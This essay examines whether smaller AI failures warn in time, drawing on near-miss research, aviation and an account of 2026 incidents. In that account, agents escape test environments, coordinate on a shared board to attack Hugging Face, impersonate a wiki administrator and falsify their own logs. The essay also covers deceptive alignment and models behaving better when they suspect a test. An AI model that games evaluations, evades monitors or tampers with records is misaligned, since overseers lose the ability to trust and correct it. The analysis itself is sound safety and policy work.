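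AI developers make a similar case for releasing models gradually. OpenAI argued in early 2023 that releasing models that were each somewhat more capable than the last would give the public time to adjust and let the company correct its mistakes while the stakes were low. A company that developed a very powerful system in secret and then released it would have only one chance to get it right. OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it earns money from each release, but the argument could still be right. Its main limitation is that developers use new models in their own laboratories before release, when the public can't yet find their faults.

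### How much the lessons could help

The earlier calculation imagined 50 serious failures, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being terminal, and found a 60 percent chance of surviving them all. Suppose now that people learn enough from each failure to cut the terminal risk of the next by a fifth. The risks are then 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on, and however many failures there are, the risks never add up to more than

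0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05

The chance of surviving all 50 rises to about 95 percent. Some variations on the same invented numbers show that the gain depends heavily on what people learn and how often.

| Effect of each survived failure | Chance of surviving all 50 |
|---|---|
| The next terminal risk falls by a fifth | 95 percent |
| The same, but only every fifth failure leads to a repair | 80 percent |
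| The same, but the lessons apply to only half of the terminal risk | 76 percent |
| Nothing carries over to the terminal risk | 60 percent |
| People relax, and the next terminal risk rises by a fiftieth | 43 percent |

Even in the best case, about nine tenths of the danger lies in the first ten failures, before the lessons have accumulated.

The 95 percent figure is realistic only if five conditions hold:

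- The warning comes before the catastrophe.
- People notice it and see it as a failure.
- It shares a cause with the catastrophe, so that repairing one fault helps prevent the other.
- Someone acts on it.
- Enough time remains to finish the repair.

If each of the five conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of holding for a particular danger, the chance that all five held would be only about 33 percent.

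*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay calling for an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, sets a higher standard. The event must be sudden and surprising, and it must turn people against further AI development. The essay therefore counts a warning as weaker if the public responds by building resilience. Buterin would count a pandemic that led cities to clean their indoor air as a successful warning. He would have a good case when the danger is engineered plagues, but cleaner air would do much less to protect people from a misaligned AI.

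### Narrow escapes that look like successes

People often fail to see a near miss as a failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. In the study, students, and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the ratings for both differed significantly from those for the manager whose mission failed.

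In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, two groups saw data on past failures, and one also read a paragraph about near misses. Participants with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

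A narrow escape can be evidence of safety, but it is usually weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to have a good design that fails in 10 percent of storms or a poor one that fails in 40 percent. The engineer should then put the risk of failure in a storm at 25 percent. If the part survives one storm, that estimate should fall only to 22 percent. Someone who treats the part's survival as proof of a good design will take risks that the evidence doesn't justify, as in the last row of the table.

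Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. However, the effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. On PreventionWeb, the researchers give the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city, which residents could take as a sign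 of danger or of safety. The wording of a report on an AI incident may therefore affect what a company does next.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how deadly this mistake can be. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died. Gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters' joints on several earlier flights, but the shuttle had come home safely each time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold weather would make the seals less effective and urged NASA to postpone the launch. Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes the reply of Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. The earlier warnings shared a cause with the disaster, and delaying the launch would have been easy. But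 after 24 missions, the people in charge had come to treat damaged seals as acceptable.

Near misses can also go unreported. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined anomalies from two decades of NASA's unmanned flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). A low incident count may therefore mean either that an organization is safe or that its staff are not reporting incidents. An AI company under pressure to release a model before its rivals could face the same problem.

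### The rehearsal for COVID-19

Pandemic preparation is one test of whether people act on a widely noticed warning. The 2003 SARS outbreak infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health authorities contained it. The virus was closely related to the one that causes COVID-19, and governments had 16 years between the two outbreaks to prepare. Few warnings will meet the conditions about cause and time as well as SARS did.

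The places hit hardest by earlier outbreaks learned the most from them. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. After an outbreak of the related disease MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases. Scientists also learned from their work on SARS and MERS which viral protein a COVID-19 vaccine should target.

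Other countries gradually forgot the lesson. The United States used tens of millions of masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and mostly did not replace them. A team in Houston had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to fund them. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both went on to have very high death tolls. The countries that did learn still saved many lives, because each government could protect its own people to some extent. Such uneven learning would help much less against a danger that one careless country or company could unleash on everyone.

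COVID-19 was a far larger warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts its toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and says that societies have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world suddenly start working properly. They would not be surprised if people did little in response to a clear AI warning, or responded in a way that backfired. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, writes that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone" and objects to the hope that a smaller disaster would win easy support for AI safety.

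These are good reasons not to expect a disaster to produce good policy by itself, but the Flash Crash and Taiwan show that officials sometimes respond well. In both cases, a few authorities were responsible and could order the repairs. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that governments in a crisis often adopt whatever policies are ready and seem easy. Anyone who expects to learn from AI failures therefore has a reason to draft the response in advance.

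AI companies' customers have already ignored one clear warning. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update. The AI Futures Project points out that millions of people resumed asking it factual questions once it returned, and that the Defense Department signed contracts with xAI and three rivals the same summer. A contract doesn't show that the military gave Grok important decisions. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on failures in minor roles delaying an AI's use in more important ones, and this failure seems to have caused very little delay.

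People may also disagree about what caused a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that investigators can usually trace a transport crash to a faulty product, which hurts the manufacturer's reputation at once, whereas researchers still argue about whether social media causes the harms that people blame on it. The cause of an engineered plague would probably be disputed too. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder still to show that an AI model had helped someone make a pathogen. The attacker might have spread the work over several accounts, or used an open model that left no records with any company.

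Some repairs, such as installing air filters in schools, protect people from the next airborne pathogen even if nobody knows whether AI helped design the last one. This is an advantage of hardening over rules for AI developers. But a severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while AI companies continued their work, which would use up the time that the warning was supposed to provide.

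### What airlines learned from near misses

Aviation provides the best evidence that an industry can learn from small failures. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

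In 1976, the United States opened a confidential reporting system for such incidents. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the regulator that can suspend their licences, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident, as quoted by Georgetown University, is also broad. It covers anything short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation" of an aircraft, so a crew can report an event without deciding whether it almost caused a crash. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* credits airlines' success in part to such rules and to the rules of thumb that investigators use to recognize a meaningful deviation.

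Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, put the risk on American commercial flights at only 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. But they also found that while airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', they made changes after near misses only when the danger was obvious. For example, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before, but looked less closely at aircraft that rolled on the runway when they should have been standing still. Madsen suggested reviewing events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees so often that nobody worries about them. He also told The Daily Universe that airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any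 other industry.

That finding limits how far advocates of adaptation can rely on the example of aviation. Airlines became safe largely by studying crashes, each of which killed the people on one aircraft and left others to investigate. To prevent an irrecoverable failure, people would have to learn everything beforehand from lesser failures and near misses, including those that do not resemble any past disaster, and even the best industry does this poorly.

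Aviation also shows that several of the five conditions depend on institutions, which people can build. AI companies could report incidents to a confidential body outside their regulator, which could pass each warning to other companies without naming the source. This would be a bigger change for AI companies than for airlines, which fly similar aircraft and gain little from a competitor's crash. An AI company may regard the details of a failure as a trade secret, or fear that sharing them would help attackers.

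### A system that behaves well until it can win

Smaller failures may never give warning if the AI system is deceptive. If a model has goals that its developers did not intend, and can predict that they will retrain it if it reveals those goals, it has a reason to behave well in every minor role until nobody can correct it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A long record of good behaviour would not help developers detect it, because an honest system would produce the same record.

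Correcting visible faults could make the remaining dangers harder to see. In the discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant expected developers to gradually remove other kinds of failure until only "patient+treacherous" ones were left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 misaligned systems would misbehave early and 10 would wait. If testing catches 95 percent of the first group and none of the second, fewer than 15 misaligned systems remain. That is a great improvement, but about two thirds of those left would be waiting, compared with a tenth at the start, so a period without visible failures would be weaker evidence of safety than before.

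An optimist can answer that some deceptive system would act too soon. If 20 misaligned systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of acting rashly, the chance that at least one does so is about 88 percent. A system might act rashly because it misjudges its own strength, or because it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has different goals. This argument depends on the systems being different. If all 20 were copies of one model in similar circumstances, they would probably make the same decision, and the chance of a warning would fall towards 10 percent.

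The participant who expected patient failures thought it fairly unlikely, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, that all AI systems would want to take over and that people would see nothing frightening except a failed attempt. Another participant argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do alarming damage from one strong enough to take over, and that rapid progress through that range would leave little time for a failed attempt.

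Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover that a system is deceptive before its behavior reveals it, by examining the model's internals with help from other AI systems. An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 supports them. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result suggests that customers or regulators who can only query a model may miss what its developer could discover. It is weaker evidence about a much more capable system that is trying to avoid detection.

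Ordinary behavioural tests become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the likelier test 83 percent of the time, well above chance but below the 92 percent for people. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

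Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. In tests designed to tempt it, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards. The trained model also reasoned more often that someone might be testing it, and the researchers found that this belief by itself made covert behaviour less likely. So some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

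Anthropic had the same problem that month with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The experiment cast doubt on the ordinary test results, but it also gave developers a way to check them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This kind of check works only if researchers can identify the relevant activity, and nobody has shown that they could do so in a system far more capable than they are.

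A laboratory result of this kind can serve as a warning incident while doing unusually little harm. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* complains that many people define a warning as whatever would convince them. When these people hear about deceptive models, they call the danger theoretical and say they will care once a model deceives people without doing real harm. Developers have now published several examples. If people accept such findings as warnings, they no longer have to wait for a deceptive system to fail in public, but developers must look for deception while they can still correct it.

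## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about warning and control

Between April and September 2026, AI agents at several companies escaped from tests and training runs and interfered with other people's computers. An agent is an AI system that does a task by itself, running programs and using websites. Because these agents did little lasting damage, their escapes are the best test so far of the reply that recoverable failures will reveal a danger in time.

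| Incident | When it happened | Who was affected | When it was detected and disclosed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in hacking tests | From April | Three outside organizations | Anthropic found the intrusions in a review in late July and disclosed them on July 30 | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agents on an old German-language wiki | May | The wiki and its administrator | OpenAI apparently knew for months; the public learned in early September | No public response before September |
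| Agents under test at Australia's Medicare portal | June | An Australian government service | Public by early October | Added to calls for rules on testing |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, at least one other company and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20 and said so the next day | OpenAI paused some training and began tightening security, monitoring and incident response |
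| Claude agent in tests by the UK's AISI | July | People the agent approached under invented identities | Public by August 6 | AISI published an incident report |
| OpenAI agent in a training run | September 20 | An outside chatbot | OpenAI disclosed it by September 25 | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models |

The list is incomplete. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that by October AI companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments had gone wrong. Many of these cases may be trivial, but someone has to read them to determine which.

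### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of any of these incidents is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests advanced AI systems. Two METR staff spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

On July 8, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. One started a message board on infrastructure the agents shared, and over 50 others found it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

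The agents did not need to break into another company's systems in order to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours but did not use it, because they assumed the scoring program would read a record of each run and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked the other company to get around that check. OpenAI had never built it, so the universal cheat would have worked.

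In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The explanation changed after a month of investigation, which is a reason to treat first accounts of such incidents as provisional.

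Two of METR's findings bear on whether people could count on noticing the next incident. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but developers rely on these records to learn what an agent has done.

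The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The earlier calculation that at least one of 20 misaligned systems would probably act rashly assumed that each system decided independently. At OpenAI the decisions were not independent, because agents that found the board joined projects already under way there. That made the failure bigger and harder to overlook, which helps with warning, but it also let the agents reach results that METR thinks none could have reached alone.

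METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates it would cover and could remove non-public information, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators. Still, the broad picture is probably right, and the public usually learns far less about a failure inside an AI company. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much.

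### How long the signs went unnoticed

The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

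The wiki was one place where the behaviour was visible. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, much as other agents later did during the ExploitGym test. On May 26 they began making some edits under a name that looked identical to the administrator's. If OpenAI knew of this before July, as Moody believes, it had already seen agents that were supposed to work separately set up a channel and disguise who was using it.

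OpenAI also learned of its responsibility for the July attack in an embarrassing way. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and was told that it already had. Hugging Face's alertness also exposed failures at Anthropic, which found three intrusions of its own after the news prompted it to look. Anthropic had believed that the test environments were sealed, and Slabe quotes it as attributing that belief to "a misunderstanding".

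The July attack should have been easy to detect. OpenAI says the safeguards it runs on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had no such safeguards running in the laboratory. Suppose a monitor notices only 1 percent of agents taking part in an attack, and that each detection is independent. The chance that it misses all 700 agents is 0.99 to the power 700, or less than one in a thousand. But the same monitor would miss a single agent acting alone 99 times out of 100. The July attack was about as conspicuous as such an event could be, so catching it would be little evidence that a monitor could catch a less conspicuous one.

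The time between an incident and its detection seems to have shortened. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI took about nine days in July to connect its agents with the attack, and in September it stopped a run and told the public within five days. Advocates of adaptation would hope to see this, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the list includes only incidents that someone eventually found.

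### Pauses, promises and an accord

OpenAI stopped some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in training aimed at new products, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, after the agent in the table got past restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

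The clearest case of a warning that changed a commercial decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company found a fault before release and gave up the product, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected would happen with a paperclip-fetching robot. But the delay was short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

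On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that much of the alarm came from Jacob Coxon's resignation and from industry insiders' estimates, which journalists repeated without asking where they came from. That criticism is fair for the estimates but not for the incidents, which had victims and were recorded in messages and logs.

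The government asked for less in the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new task force. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI and fears that AI may kill everyone, greeted the choice with relief in *AI #189*. Congress had stricter proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, but according to *AI #191*, a leaked draft that Anthropic had been offering to legislators was similar and weaker. In November, Mowshowitz was blunter about the results of the promise on evaluators, calling OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded".

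Companies did more in three months than sceptics of warnings predicted, but nearly all of it was voluntary. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume when a competitor catches up.

### Carelessness or misalignment

The lessons of the incidents depend on their causes. Many security practitioners attribute them to ordinary negligence. Isolating untrusted software from a network is a decades-old practice, and in their view OpenAI failed to follow it. If they are right, explaining the incidents does not require a new theory of AI risk. IANS, which advises corporate security teams, points to gaps in monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). IANS says its experts still want to know what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

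Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities and that people are quickly losing the ability to monitor what models are thinking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the attack as a failure of both security and alignment, saying that the models, running with reduced safeguards, took actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

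Mowshowitz gives the most worrying version of this argument in his reading of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. He accepts that it behaves much better in everyday use than its predecessor, but thinks its reasoning is harder to monitor and that it avoids cheating when it expects to be caught. If he is right, incidents like those of 2026 may become rarer partly because the remaining failures are harder to see, as predicted in the example of the 100 misaligned systems. This is one commentator's interpretation of OpenAI's published tests, which the company considers less alarming.

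The number of companies involved doesn't settle the dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three of the incidents Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk and asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed the same capability threshold. They may have, but they may also have been careless in the same way, since they compete for the same staff and work under the same pressure. A better test is whether agents keep escaping once companies take the standard precautions. September's escape came less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its repairs, which supports the safety researchers' view a little, although the repairs can hardly have been complete by then.

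A third group doubts that the agents' apparent intentions matter. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and Moody complains that "rogue" makes software sound like a person. Both are right to be wary of the language, but the argument for a dangerous first try requires only a system that pursues some result by means its makers did not want and fail to stop in time, whether or not it has a will of its own. The agents at OpenAI met that description for several days. Breakthrough Journal agrees that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

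### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle course

Narayanan and Kapoor published their own assessment in an essay on September 14. They think both communities have seen something true but that each has drawn too narrow a lesson from it.

They distinguish alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from control, which restricts and monitors it from outside. They agree with the security practitioners that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI did not use them. They add that ordinary standards of organizational governance would also have been enough to prevent it. But they consider control an unsolved problem, because methods that contain today's agents may not contain more capable ones unless people invest in improving the methods. They reject the idea that controlling agents only means applying 30-year-old methods to a new kind of program.

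They name three places where the money and effort should go:

- Research on better ways to control increasingly capable agents.
- Turning existing research and known techniques into tools that companies can use.
- Changes inside organizations that make people actually use those tools.

The last is the least glamorous and, judging by what happened in July, the most urgent. OpenAI had safeguards that would have raised the alarm but didn't run them where they were needed. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI control to become both a profession and a part of every job, as cybersecurity has. They see standards for how companies govern themselves as an important way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

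Narayanan and Kapoor expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment, largely because alignment has had most of the attention. Someone who fears an AI takeover could accept this for present systems, as the AI Futures Project did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor are also "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities. The incidents show only what happened when a company did not use methods it already knew, so they do not test whether control can keep pace.

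Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with safety researchers about why a rogue agent would be dangerous. They think the safety community treats such agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes that the list of things they might do is endless. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead name particular risks and defend against each. They consider attacks on computers the urgent one, because agents can carry them out without human help. They also want defences against biological weapons and against the risks of military AI, which they have added since 2025. Naming risks gives a government specific tasks to start on. It offers less protection against a system that finds a method nobody had listed, but strong defences in computing and biology would still block many of the routes that critics describe.

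### Who should pay, and who should report

Narayanan and Kapoor want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability works better for these incidents than for an irrecoverable failure, because the victims can still sue. Slabe would go further and create a criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm.

However, liability depends on somebody noticing the harm, and Anthropic's intrusions went undetected for months. Liability could also make companies less willing to look for problems. Aviation learned from near misses partly by protecting pilots who reported their mistakes, whereas a company that finds an escape in its old test records would be collecting evidence against itself. METR's worry about deterring companies that invite investigators comes from the same problem. One solution would be to keep companies liable for damage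 but reduce the penalty when they report it promptly, and to treat escapes that harmed nobody as confidential safety reports. Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals, on research and standards, would take effect earlier and do not depend on someone being harmed.

MacCarthy and Beier would regulate the stage before release. They argue that the incidents created a new policy problem because the models had not been released, so product safety rules would not have covered them. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. This has a precedent in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, which already follow rules about experiments as well as products. Such oversight would also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test for an ordinary intervention better than licensing would, because it responds to harms that have occurred and applies to the companies that caused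 them.

### What they got wrong, and what they kept

In the last part of the September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor review their original argument and concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they say they underplayed how uneven AI abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly models could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

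These are large concessions by advocates of AI as normal technology. A year earlier, they had not thought control particularly hard and had relied on customers to demand it, but the developers in these incidents were their own customers and did not demand it. The admission about hacking also makes it harder to be confident about which skills will stay near the human level. Persuasion is one of those skills, and their account of control depends on it staying there.

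They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, the expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while its effects are still limited. They think the incidents support it, because the agents' behaviour became widely known when the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and because the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. They credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

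The evidence supports continuity for these agents, but it is less informative about agents that hide their actions well, because those would be missing from the record until someone caught them. The Anthropic incidents also show that something can count as "visible" even if nobody checks for it until three months later. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected that if their view was wrong, it would probably be wrong as a whole. They have since corrected three parts and kept the rest. Either the parts are more independent than they thought, which makes the remaining ones easier to defend, or more of them need correcting.

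Kapoor and colleagues say it is an open question whether the public reaction will lead companies to change their behaviour. Commendably, they treat the answer as a test of how useful their framework is. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit laboratory called STABL to gather evidence on such questions, including the prospects for recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought distant in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues now describe resilience as the most neglected part of society's defences, and alignment as only one part.

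### How the warnings measured up

Of the conditions that a useful warning has to meet, the incidents clearly satisfied one. They came before any catastrophe.

People noticed the 2026 incidents late and partly by luck. From May to July, OpenAI had the evidence but did not treat it as a serious failure. After July, nobody could call the episode a success because an outside company had suffered a break-in. This may have protected OpenAI from the usual complacency about near misses, and OpenAI calls the episode a warning shot. The tens of thousands of cases under investigation pose a new difficulty because staff who see minor escapes every day may stop reacting to them, as NASA did with damaged seals. Zvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in October. Whatever the reasons, safety staff need to feel secure if a company wants to hear bad news from them.

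The incidents share causes with some possible catastrophes but not others. They resemble an AI takeover in that agents broke rules they had recognized, worked together against their overseers' wishes and tampered with records, while weak containment let them reach outside systems. Repairing the containment and the training that rewarded such behaviour should also reduce the risk from more capable systems. But these agents were trying to get a passing score within days and acted conspicuously, so developers have had little practice at catching a system that waits. The incidents are nearly useless as a warning about engineered plagues, and they provide no evidence about a permanent seizure of power, in which the AI would be doing what its operators asked.

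The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* cites an encouraging precedent, the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got loose in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet. It argues that a harmless kind of accident let institutions prepare for deliberate attacks, and that people should even welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The precedent is apt but more mixed than the paper suggests. The United States set up its first computer emergency response team within weeks of the worm, but such institutions are slow to change what everyone else does, and far larger worms were still spreading through Windows machines 15 years later. In 2026 the companies responsible for the failures made most of the changes, and as of November neither the accord nor the promises about evaluators had given an outsider the power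 to stop a dangerous test.

The remaining condition is time to finish the repairs. OpenAI published its plan on August 26, which called for work on networks, monitoring, training and incident response. Another agent escaped on September 20, and two months later the company had a newer, more capable model on the market.

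## How quickly could AI capability become unrecoverable harm?

The companies responsible for the incidents of 2026 had weeks or months to respond before anything worse happened. The time to respond to a later failure would depend on how fast AI capabilities grow and how soon a new capability could cause irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about both, but members of the two groups have also written down many points of agreement.

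### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps attended a workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed eleven points of agreement. Its co-authors included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*.

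Much of the list depends on the idea of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), here meaning AI systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology. For example, if AI takes over one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically.

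Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They doubt this will happen because they think building such a system requires long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. Their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

The expected dates for strong AGI are closer than the general dispute suggests. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, and everyone thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores or failures at simple tasks would therefore do little to show who is right.

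Both sides also wrote that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but the essay quotes their earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Both sides therefore accept evidence about self-improvement as a test.

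### How much faster research has become

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to the company's own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

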